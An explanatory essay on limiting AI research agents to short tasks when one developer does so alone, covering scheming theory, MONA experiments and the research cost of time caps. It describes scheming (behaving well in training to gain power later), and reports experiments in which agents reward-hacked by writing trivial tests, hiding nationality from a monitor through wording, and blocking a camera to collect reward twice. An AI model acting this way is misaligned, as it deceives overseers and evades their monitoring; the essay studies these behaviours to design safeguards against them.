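# Short-horizon limits on AI research agents when one cautious developer adopts them and its competitors do not

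## What is a short-horizon restriction, and why would one developer adopt it alone?

A short-horizon restriction is a rule that limits an AI developer's systems to short tasks, either in training or in use. It is meant to give the systems less reason and less opportunity to pursue long-term goals that the developer never intended. The rule especially affects AI research agents, which write code, run experiments and analyse results with little human help. Developers use these agents in their own research, so limiting task length can slow that research down.

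The research divides broadly into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, and safety research, which makes them trustworthy and keeps people able to oversee and control them. The core of safety research is alignment, which tries to give a system the goals its developers intend. Other branches include interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (ways for people to check work they could not have done themselves).

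The usual measure of an AI agent's time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of human professionals, that the model completes on its own half the time. The tasks behind the measure ranged from one second to 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the figure as the length of time an agent can act on its own. An agent might finish in twenty minutes a job that takes a person a day. A developer that writes an eight-hour limit into its rules therefore has to specify whether it means hours of human work or hours of agent running time.

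### Scheming, and why it needs a long-term goal

The main worry behind the restriction is scheming, which means behaving well in training or testing to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists three conditions a system must meet before it can scheme. It must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards, have goals that reach beyond the current episode, and conclude that scoring well now will give it or other AI systems more power to advance those goals later.

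An episode is the stretch of activity over which training computes a system's reward. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, some process scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Events after the scoring do not affect the adjustment.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses a toy example to show the role of a long-term goal. Trainers want an agent on a three-by-three grid to reach corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B. It will run five times, and the trainers can modify it after each of the first two runs, but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, the trainers modify it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, the trainers leave it unchanged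 and it reaches B on the remaining three. An agent whose goal covers all five runs therefore does best by imitating an agent with the right goal during training, provided it understands the training setup. An agent whose goal covers only the current run gains nothing by waiting, so it goes to B on the first run, and the trainers see the fault and correct it.

A developer might keep an AI system's goals short to avoid the failures that are hardest to detect and correct. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a powerful system that pursues an undesirable goal over a long horizon as the greatest concern. Systems with short-range goals can still do harm, for example by flattering users or making biased loan decisions, but the paper classes such faults as easier to identify and address.

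All of this assumes that we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as making plans to pursue objectives. Carlsmith makes this assumption openly, though he does not consider it innocuous. Under it, he estimated a roughly 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better than human-level system given standard training on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He calls the number a gut estimate and names training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to lower that chance.

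### From long tasks to long-term goals

Carlsmith begins with a point against the argument that long tasks make long-term goals more likely. Training on month-long episodes penalises a system for ignoring consequences that fall within the month. But, as with five-minute episodes, it puts no direct pressure on the system to care about anything after the episode ends, and a system that gives up reward during the episode for the sake of later gains loses score.

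Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that longer episodes raise the risk. His most concrete reason is that neural networks probably hold goals as a tangle of habits, rules of thumb and patterns of attention, so training can't simply swap one objective for another. To turn such a system into a schemer, training would have to build much more than the goal, including a habit of reasoning about distant consequences and a decent model of them. Training on month-long tasks would build much of that anyway. Carlsmith also has an intuition that a system that has learnt to care about a whole year is likelier to drift into caring about the indefinite future, but he calls it very hazy and says he does not know how to justify it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a more mechanical route, in which performing well requires planning across episodes, for instance because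 actions have permanent consequences.

A stronger argument does not assume that the system has goals extending beyond the end of the episode. A system that aims only to maximize its score can benefit only from manipulation that pays off within five minutes if episodes last that long, but with month-long episodes it can gain by joining an effort to seize control of the scoring process that takes three weeks to succeed. Carlsmith observes that misaligned systems that are not schemers resemble schemers more as episodes get longer.

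Rohin Shah, who heads work on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, is less worried. Speaking for himself in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he expected training episodes to last a week or a month at most. The natural prediction is then a system that looks for ways to score well by the end of the week, which falls far short of the ambition that would make taking over the world useful. He accepts that short-range deceit might generalise into something longer, but does not expect this by default. The Google DeepMind paper of 2025 takes a similar view. It rates the step from flawed training to undesirable long-horizon goals as "very unlikely to plausible", the most uncertain link in its chain, and its authors had not yet observed a case. A developer that shortens its training episodes is therefore guarding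 against a mechanism that these researchers find credible but had not seen at work.

### Three restrictions under one name

"Only short tasks" can mean three different rules, and a developer can adopt any one of them without the others.

The argument about scheming most directly supports shortening training episodes, because this rule targets the system's motives. The hope is that a system whose rewards all arrive within an hour will develop goals that extend no further than that, or at least will not develop the habits of thought that long-range scheming requires.

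A cap on running time limits an agent's opportunity to act. The developer stops each agent after, say, two hours, regardless of how it trained the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why duration itself matters. A model that runs longer has more chances to take unwanted actions, and when its actions unfold over hours, days or weeks, a check on each single action can miss their combined effect. A cap gives a person or a monitoring program a shorter sequence of actions to follow. It does not change the goals the agent acquired in training, so an agent with a long-term goal still has it after the two hours.

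A developer can also forbid memory between tasks by wiping the agent's notes, files and conversation history when each task ends. Without this rule, an agent can carry one plan through a hundred permitted two-hour tasks, which together make a two-hundred-hour project. Carlsmith suggests a related idea, that a system which cares only about the reward for its next step is best thought of as a succession of distinct agents. But a wipe removes only what the agent stored outside its parameters, so if an unwanted goal is in the parameters, every fresh copy starts with it. The agent on the grid can visit A during training and B afterwards without any stored notes, as long as it knows which run it is in. The rule is also hard to keep in research, where a new task often starts from the code and results of the last one.

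### Why short training does not guarantee short-range behaviour

Agents trained on short episodes can still act over long periods, and some training methods rely on this. One such method is described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA removes the later rewards, which is the same as setting the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a bonus for steps that look likely to help later, without waiting to see whether they do. The agent can then learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

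Farquhar and colleagues note that even without the bonus, an agent with short-sighted training can act in ways that work over many steps. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next fragment of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs. The method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning itself creates for cheating over several steps, but a system might still cheat in that way for some other reason.

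A system can also learn goals that extend beyond the training episode. Suppose that training rewards a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. Carlsmith points out that "collect coins for the next ten minutes" and "collect coins for all time" may earn the same reward, in which case the reward would not favour the shorter-term goal. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion. A developer can counter this by offering the system a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and penalising it for accepting. This works best before the system understands that it is in training, because afterwards a system that wants coins for all time may decline the trade to keep its goal from being changed.

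The period that a developer calls an episode may not be the period over which training actually teaches the system to plan. Carlsmith reports an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could each day either take one point of reward for itself or leave ten points for the next day's agent. If each day were a separate episode, the agent should take its point. With a common algorithm called Q-learning, which was nominally set to ignore later days, some agents learnt to leave the ten points almost 90% of the time. So a developer that sets its episodes at one hour has not yet shown that its training doesn't reward planning over longer periods. It also has to examine how the algorithm credits actions with reward, and preferably test it.

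### Why a developer might act alone

Developers weigh the same arguments and reach different conclusions. One who shares Carlsmith's 25% estimate could reasonably accept substantially slower research in exchange for a rule that lowers that risk, while one whose view is closer to Shah's would expect a much smaller benefit from the same slowdown. Even a developer who favors the idea must still decide when to apply it. Farquhar and colleagues, who designed a short-sighted training method, do not recommend it for today's systems because they think the harm such systems can do is limited. They developed it in advance for systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

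Developers have a commercial incentive to build AI systems that can work on longer tasks. OpenAI says long-running models can solve difficult, open-ended problems. Carlsmith expects customers to ask for systems that pursue aims such as a company's profit over the next year, and expects developers to provide them. He thinks much alignment work could be done without long-horizon training, but considers it a fair concern that short-horizon methods may not keep up with systems trained directly on long tasks.

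Without a rule that sets the same cap for everyone, each developer decides for itself, and a competitor's promise would offer little protection. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company that wants to drop a published commitment will manage to do so. His example was Anthropic, which softened the wording of its safety policy in later versions. He thought the softening was right, because the best safety measures change as research does. A developer that takes scheming seriously may therefore have to choose between restricting its own agents alone and not restricting them at all.

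The cautious developer then has to judge the restriction's drawbacks, which it can do in two ways. The within-laboratory comparison is between the developer's own safety research and its own capabilities research, and it shows which slows down more when the cap applies to both alike. The cross-developer comparison is between the developer's slowed safety research and the capabilities research of an unrestricted competitor, which has not slowed. An unrestricted competitor is one that lets its agents train and run on tasks of any length. This is an idealisation, since real developers restrict their agents to differing degrees.

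## How much research does the restriction cost the developer that adopts it?

The retained fraction is research speed under the restriction divided by research speed without it. If a project takes ten weeks under the restriction and would have taken five without it, the retained fraction is 0.5. The restriction can slow research in two ways. Short training episodes may produce a less capable agent, and a cap on running time interrupts the work, because a person or a program has to check each piece before the next agent starts.

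Researchers have tested what short-sighted training does to capability, though only on small, artificial tasks. For the interruptions, a rough calculation has to do.

### Training without later rewards

The tests are of MONA, a training method in which an agent learns only from the reward for its current step and a bonus that an overseer gives to steps that look useful. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as a stretch of activity that ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it can react to. For a chatbot, a step might be one turn of the conversation.

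Write r₁ for the reward at the present step, r₂ for the reward at the next step, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … (up to the end of the episode)

where γ, from 0 to 1, is the discount factor. An action that earns nothing now but makes a large r₃ likely can therefore win. Purely myopic training keeps only r₁, and MONA favours the action with the highest value of

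r₁ + A₁

where A₁, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

In an invented example, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9, and the program passes 60% of them, which earns another 0.6. Trivial tests earn only 0.8, but the program passes them all, which earns another 1.0. With γ set to 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA trains the agent to write tests using only the reward for the tests, so it favours thorough ones, by 0.9 to 0.8. It uses the pass rate only to train the agent to write programs.

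Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, reward and approval. A MONA agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer, but it gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward several steps later.

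Two more proofs indicate how much ability the agent could keep. If the approval equals the true value of each position under the best possible continuation, MONA's agent does as well as any agent could. If the approval equals the value of each position when a particular expert takes over, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Both proofs assume that training finds the best behaviour for its objective. The first also requires an approver who already knows how to finish the task perfectly from any point, and no such person exists in research.

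Much existing training is already short-sighted in this sense. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP in June 2025 that developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually optimise one response at a time, which is close to MONA. The restriction would mainly affect agents that learn to do long pieces of work. Lindner's example was a research agent that might otherwise work for a day before anyone scored the result. Under MONA it would work for perhaps an hour, and the overseer would then judge whether its approach was good.

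### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where the agent could cheat over several steps. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far into the future they optimized them.

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short Python problem, wrote ten test cases and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, less a small penalty for length. The tests counted for a tenth as much as the program, so ordinary training gave the agent a strong incentive to write tests that were easy to pass. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such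 problems well and would otherwise have had little to learn.

Over ten training runs for each method, the ordinary agents scored well on their own tests and badly on a separate set of good tests that they never saw. In a typical case that Lindner described to Filan, the agent tests only one corner case, such as an empty list that should give zero, and then writes a program that always returns zero. MONA's agents scored higher on the separate tests, which are the measure a developer cares about, although they scored lower on their own.

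Filan asked why short-horizon training would avoid trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the grading model had probably scored broader tests higher without being told to, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Both methods used the same grader, so the training horizon still explains the difference between them. But MONA's good result may have depended on the grader's preference for broader tests.

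The loan experiment used the same language model. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

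The ordinary agents almost never triggered the monitor, yet they scored higher than an agent could without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agents' scores fell sharply, which shows that the rewritten text carried nationality in a hidden form. In one pair of applications, identical except that one teacher was Welsh and the other English, the agent described the same finances more doubtfully for the English teacher. MONA's agents reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing it did not affect their scores. They earned less reward than the ordinary agents, but the entire difference came from the ordinary agents' use of information that a fair lender should ignore.

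In the third experiment, the agent's job was to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera's view could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it learnt to block the camera.

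In the coding experiment, the restriction improved performance. Lindner told Filan that MONA could plausibly also do so with current ways of building AI systems. But this benefit depends on a flaw in the reward. Where the reward measures success accurately, ordinary training has no trick to learn, and short-sighted training can at best match it. The researchers chose settings with flawed rewards to study cheating, so their results don't show how often a laboratory's own research tasks have the same problem.

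### Good approval is hard to supply

On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the overseer's approval to make its judgement worse. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to look to do its job well. If the agent looked too far ahead, it cheated by blocking the camera. Even with a lot of noise, a horizon in between gave good performance without cheating, but a developer would have to know which horizons to try.

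Developers have to choose such a horizon by trial and error. Longer horizons usually produce more capable agents, but Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that considers one step collects a total reward of 91 and an agent that considers two steps collects −91. The extra step leads the second agent towards a gain that comes just before a large loss.

Lindner advised using the longest step in which the developer thinks the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. A more capable model can do more damage in an hour, so under this rule the developer has to shorten the step as the model improves, and will probably lose more research over time. But better oversight could allow longer steps, since an overseer with good AI assistance might be able to judge longer pieces of work.

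A developer might also try to save effort by letting another AI system finish the task and basing its approval on the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. They had a frozen copy of the decision-making agent decide from the rewritten application, then approved the rewriting according to how well the decision turned out. The agent being trained soon learnt to convey nationality through the tone of its text, and the frozen copy used that signal in its decisions, so multi-step cheating returned even though the training was still short-horizon.

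So the overseer has to approve a step by judging whether it seems sensible, without looking at the outcome. In the strictest version, the overseer judges whether the step would help them finish the task personally. This is very safe, but it rules out any plan that the overseer could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect a looser version to work better in many cases. In that version, the overseer estimates how useful the step would be if the agent carried on. They also suggest that an overseer could commission a research team or open a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. However, a trader who notices the agent's trick may bet on its success without telling anyone.

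In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the same grid to test what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. He first confirmed the original contrast using results that MONA's designers had released. Ordinary training produced an agent that cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the job properly in 7.7%. With ideal approval, MONA's agent cheated in 0.0% and did the job properly in 99.9%. This check did not include a fresh training run at full scale, so it is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

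Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple models trained on sample moves. One predicted how likely a move was to lead to proper behaviour, the other how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. His best agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.

This apparently severe loss of useful behaviour probably has more to do with how the experiment was run than with learned approval. The agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. Heath attributes the result to too little training, and points out that an agent which fails at everything has no chance to cheat. With more training, the agent might have learnt either to do the job or to block the camera.

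Approval also takes money and time. Filan suggested that MONA might need less computation than ordinary training to pass credit back through an episode. Lindner agreed, but expected the approval itself to be expensive. He had also seen MONA learn from fewer examples in some experiments, because it finds good first steps sooner and then explores from there. He did not think the question of efficiency was settled yet.

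### Good ideas that the overseer would reject

An agent that learns only what its overseer approves of will miss some excellent strategies. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Their example is move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved of it beforehand, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

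Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was more favorable to MONA than its designers assumed. Commentators found the move strange but did not dismiss it, and they seemed to understand it after some thought. Other discoveries by Go programs make sense only after a player follows them for about ten more moves, and a game typically lasts around 200. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead might therefore approve many of them. Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but neither could predict the result.

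Lindner is optimistic about research because he thinks people can judge ideas they couldn't have come up with themselves. He often reads a student's proposal that would not have occurred to him and thinks somebody should definitely do it. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is, and with better researchers as overseers it could improve further. He hoped such agents would be good enough to automate alignment research, but did not claim they would match the best that ordinary training might produce.

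I find the argument from judging ideas persuasive for proposals that an expert can assess in an hour, but weaker for research directions that look unpromising for months before they work. An overseer who approves only steps that seem sensible would reject these directions, and nobody would find out what the laboratory had missed.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also does not settle how large the loss would be. It says that limiting the planning horizon should not hurt performance on short tasks, but that a naive version could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many tasks people want AI systems to do. The paper proposes approval as the remedy. It treats MONA as an exception among methods that limit how hard an agent optimises, because researchers had tried it on modern language models, but still calls for more experiments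 to find out whether such methods can compete. Four of MONA's designers also worked on this paper, so it isn't an independent assessment.

### Do long-horizon systems have a large advantage?

The experiments compare short-horizon agents with long-horizon ones, but a laboratory also has people who can do the long-term planning. They can choose the research question, break it into short tasks, hand these to agents and decide what to do with the results. A long-horizon agent would then have to outperform people assisted by capable short-horizon agents, which is much harder than outperforming people on their own. If it did so only narrowly, the developer would lose little research by adopting the restriction.

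*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes a similar view of AI systems that work more like tools, carrying out well-defined tasks with limited resources. It accepts that having a person issue every command will slow things down, but says this "arguably doesn't leave too much value on the table". Finding a cure for a disease, for example, takes deep expertise but rarely requires a fully autonomous agent. This is a reasonable argument about what AI systems can achieve, but it is less reassuring about how fast they can achieve it, since a laboratory in a race would worry about the delay from human commands.

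Long-horizon training might also be poor value. As episodes get longer, a single score has to cover more actions, so it gives less information about which ones helped. Long tasks also provide fewer training examples. If the returns fall and the costs rise quickly enough, the most economical training length could stay far below the length an AI system would need to plan a takeover.

There are good reasons not to rely on this. Deep learning has often done best when developers trained a system directly on the final result instead of dividing the problem into parts. AI systems did become useful for short tasks first, but this is weak evidence because we would expect it even if they later became just as useful for long ones. OpenAI's 2026 account of models whose work can unfold over days or weeks suggests that the useful length has grown, although an agent can work for days without having trained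 on episodes that long.

Even a small advantage from training on long tasks could change what developers do. Suppose such training helped no more than a 50% increase in computing power would. A cautious laboratory could accept that loss, but almost everyone else would probably train on long tasks unless they shared its worries about long-horizon systems. People who agree that the technical advantage is modest can therefore still disagree about whether short-horizon systems will remain common.

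The horizon that counts as "short" can also grow. A developer that always trains its agents at whatever length is currently easiest gives up almost no research, but it is doing what a company with no interest in safety would do, and the risk rises as the easiest length increases. To get lasting protection from the restriction, the developer has to hold the limit below the length it would otherwise choose and find ways to do long tasks with agents trained only on short ones.

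That also suggests how to measure the loss. Researchers could choose a month-long project, try to complete it with agents trained on one-hour tasks, and compare the time and quality with those of agents trained on the whole project. None of the experiments described here did this for real AI research, so we can't tell from them what fraction of its research a restricted developer would retain. Lindner told Filan that his team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but had not managed to. When they began, agents explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to improve them on complex tasks. He expected this to be much easier by mid-2025, but still considered the trade-off between safety and performance an open question.

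### When does a cap on running time matter?

A cap costs nothing if the agent couldn't have done useful work beyond it anyway. METR's time horizon offers a rough way to check.

A fixed limit can slow the developer's research more as its agents improve. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours, left alone with a job that takes a person two hours, fails half the time, and it generally does worse on longer jobs. The developer already has to check its work often, so a cap at eight hours of human work would hardly change anything. If a later agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the same cap interrupts jobs that it could often have finished.

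A 50% success rate is low for research that other research will build on, so a developer might prefer to compare its cap with the 80% horizon, which is shorter. A cap can be longer than any job the agent does reliably but shorter than some jobs it sometimes completes. By ruling out those longer jobs, the developer loses occasional successes but avoids many failures.

METR's measure is less useful for the agents that a cap would affect most, because its tasks took people at most 16 hours. A developer can't learn much from it about how well an agent would handle a project of a week or a month.

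### What the interruptions cost

In an illustrative example, a project would take a person 40 hours, and an agent that works ten times as fast finishes it in four. Whenever an agent stops, a person spends 15 minutes checking its work before the next agent starts. Without a cap, the person checks the work once, at the end, and the project takes 4.25 hours.

| Limit on each episode | Checks | Hours of agent work | Hours of checking | Total hours | Retained fraction |
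|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.00 |
| One hour of running time | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Four hours of human work | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| One hour of human work | 40 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0.30 |

The agent does the same amount of work in every row, and all of the delay comes from checking. A one-hour limit leaves 85% of the speed if it refers to the agent's running time and 30% if it refers to the time a human would need for the same work, because this agent does an hour of human work in six minutes.

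Faster agents make the problem worse. If the agent were 100 times as fast as a person, the project would take 0.65 hours without a limit and 10.4 hours with a limit of one hour of human work, for a retained fraction of about 0.06. The limited project would take that long because the person would still need ten hours for the checks.

The example makes some assumptions that are unfavorable to the restriction. It assumes that a person can check 40 hours' worth of work in 15 minutes if it all arrives at once. If a proper review at the end took 2.5 hours, the project would take 6.5 hours without any cap, and a limit of four hours of human work would not slow it down. Frequent checks can also save time by catching mistakes early. If the uncapped agent failed half the time and had to start over, it would need two attempts on average, or 8.5 hours. If checks after each hour's worth of work caught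 every mistake before it wasted much time, the retained fraction under the tightest limit would rise from 0.30 to about 0.61.

Other assumptions understate how much research the developer loses. The example assumes that each new agent can continue immediately, but if the developer wipes the agents' memory between tasks, each one has to read the code and the earlier results first. Three minutes of reading per episode would add two hours to a project with 40 episodes and lower its retained fraction to about 0.27. Some work is also hard to divide into pieces, such as finding a fault that shows up only after several hours of tests.

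Parallel work can remove much of the delay if the laboratory has enough reviewers. Agents can work on one project while a person checks another, so the laboratory could finish almost as many projects as before, even though each still takes 14 hours under the tightest limit. If reviewers are scarce, the laboratory finishes far fewer projects. Ten hours of a reviewer's time would be enough for 40 uncapped projects but only one with hourly checks, which gives a retained fraction of 0.025. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents is more likely to run short of reviewers than of agents.

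Splitting a single project among several agents has limited benefit. If all 40 pieces were independent, 40 agents could finish them in six minutes, but one person would still need ten hours to check them, and five people would need two hours. In research, the pieces often depend on each other, because the result of one experiment determines which to run next.

Automated checking makes the biggest difference. If a monitoring program took one minute to check each of the 40 episodes, and a person spent 15 minutes checking the whole project at the end, the total would be about 4.9 hours and the retained fraction 0.86. A cap slows only the work that agents do, so the overall slowdown also depends on the share of research that AI systems lead, and laboratories publish figures on that share.

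Most of the research lost in this example therefore depends on how far the developer trusts its monitoring program. To catch harm that appears only when the pieces are combined, the program would have to track the work across episodes. A developer whose program could do this reliably would have less need for the cap.

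## Inside one laboratory, does safety research lose less than capabilities research?

Under the restriction, the developer keeps a fraction s of its safety research speed and a fraction c of its capabilities research speed. If s is 0.8 and c is 0.6, both slow down, but capabilities research slows more.

Research that is hard to automate can still have a high retained fraction. If people do all the work on a question, a limit on agents doesn't slow it, so its retained fraction is 1 even if progress is slow. Most of the debate about AI research agents is about how much they can contribute to safety compared with capabilities. Those contributions affect s and c only where a short limit would reduce them.

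### Safety work that fits into short tasks

In his 2023 report, Carlsmith argues that AI systems could do much of the needed safety research without long-term goals, including work on interpretability, scalable oversight, monitoring and the general science of deep learning. Agents could propose and run short experiments, search code for bugs, attack a system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), and draft papers that people and other AI systems check at short intervals. He also expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly short, which would leave little room for long projects anyway.

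Safety does require caring about the distant future in one respect. A developer that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set the bomb off for ten years. Similarly, a research agent on a short job shouldn't cause harm that appears decades later. Carlsmith thinks people could guard against this by working out for themselves the likely effects of an agent's proposals.

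A harder objection is that safety may depend on some enormous project that only a powerful system pursuing long-term results could carry out. Carlsmith gives this less weight than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, does, and uses an example about money to explain why.

Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system can work out how, but it optimises only for the reward for its next suggestion and isn't powerful enough to seize control of the rewards. The person asks for a plan and judges it, then asks for and judges each next step as circumstances change. If the person can recognise good steps, the system earns the most reward by suggesting them, and the person may end up with a billion dollars.

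One could object that superhuman planning towards a distant result is dangerous whatever its source. Carlsmith accepts that the system plans far ahead, but says it does so only to earn a reward now, so it has no motive of its own to gather power for later. The approach depends on the person being able to judge whether each step is good, including whether it is legal and ethical.

Carlsmith lists four reasons why someone might accept all this and still be pessimistic:

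- The work might be too hard for people even to check. Yudkowsky's favourite example is building controllable nanotechnology.
- Developers might not have enough control over training to produce a system that cares only about the short term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner.
- The method might not keep up with training long-horizon systems directly.

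He considers all four fair. About checking, he adds that a system that can talk people into approving bad plans would give them plans that look good and don't work, which is still much better than plans for a takeover. But useless plans that pass review would slow research, so they could lower s a great deal.

The argument so far applies to capabilities research as well. Capabilities researchers also run short experiments, hunt for bugs, and can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. To conclude that s is larger than c, we need a reason to think that capabilities research depends more on long tasks than safety research does.

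One reason is that some capabilities research aims to produce long-horizon agents. A developer that refuses to train on long episodes can do little of that research.

Measuring progress may also take longer in capabilities research. Suppose agents can already do most jobs that take a week. To find out whether a new training method improves them further, researchers would naturally try them on harder jobs, and each trial could take weeks. They would have to speed up the trials or find a quick measurement that predicts their results. Safety researchers have always needed quick substitutes, because it is too dangerous to test whether a system is only pretending to be trustworthy by giving it enough power to take over.

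Some capabilities work avoids the problem. Researchers who make a model cheaper to run only have to confirm that its ability hasn't changed. Those who work on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, can measure how well the model predicts text.

### Capabilities research has quicker scores

The opposite case starts with the work of checking results. In the earlier example of a 40-hour project, when tasks were limited to one hour of human work, the retained fraction was 0.86 if a program checked each piece but only 0.30 if a person did. A field with good automatic scores can therefore lose much less under such a limit than one that relies on human judgement.

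In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, researchers judge whether a change helped by a single figure, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In normal science, which includes most of physics and biology, they also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means, but further experiments can settle many of their disagreements. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle disagreements, so people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism, where he thinks people have a weak record of telling good work from bad.

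Carlsmith doesn't place all capabilities research in the first group. He says he isn't a capabilities researcher, but his impression is that the work also takes creativity, interpretation and good judgement about which experiments to run. Safety research also has figures to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. He thinks much of the rest of safety research is normal science and about as hard to evaluate as biology.

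The fields differ most in how much conceptual work they need. Safety researchers have to work out how AI systems might become dangerous, develop approaches that nobody can test yet, and combine varied evidence into a case that a system is safe. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI system that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts without major conceptual advances. He expects a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to require more of them. So a developer could keep s fairly high for a while by concentrating on experiments, some of which could test better ways of judging the conceptual work.

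Capabilities research is arguably easier to automate than safety research, however much effort people put into safety. A developer can ultimately judge its capabilities research by revenue, and perhaps later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but it has to judge alignment by human opinion, which may be wrong. It can also retry a failed capabilities project, but it may not get a second attempt after releasing a dangerous system.

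*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument. Developers can probably get fairly safe and direct, if infrequent, feedback on whether automated AI research makes money. They can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. Rewarding research that looks good to human judges is a poor substitute, because an agent can learn to produce research that only looks good.

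However, revenue comes much too late to score a two-hour task. Carlsmith similarly points out that a company can eventually see whether a business strategy made money, but that training on such slow results takes a long time and yields few examples. The long-run advantage of capabilities research therefore raises c under a short limit only where some quick score predicts the slow result. There are many such scores for coding and text prediction, but there may be none for choosing a research programme, whether in safety or capabilities.

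Omissions are a further problem for conceptual work. An expert can often check an agent's claim that a safety argument overlooks something important, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. A reviewer who sees the argument one short piece at a time would also find it hard to notice a gap in the whole. Agents can miss things in capabilities research too, such as a better model design, but researchers can at least test the designs that the agents do suggest.

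Poor evaluation also slows capabilities research. AI systems already cheat on coding tasks, and a system that flatters its users might endorse a laboratory's flawed plan for building more capable AI. Carlsmith therefore expects developers to put a lot of money into solving these problems, and the solutions may also help safety research. He warns that the solutions could come too late, after AI systems have begun to speed up AI development.

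### Safety evidence is hard to judge in pieces

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail why conceptual judgement could be such a serious obstacle. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper supports its argument with examples, includes no experiment of its own, and assumes that the agents are not scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as a good result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise cause problems because people misjudge the results in consistent ways. Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research, because capabilities researchers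 can usually measure the property they want to improve.

The main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they have to combine results from honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and studies of a model's internals. Even if every result is correct, the combined estimate can be misleading because the results may depend on the same hidden assumption.

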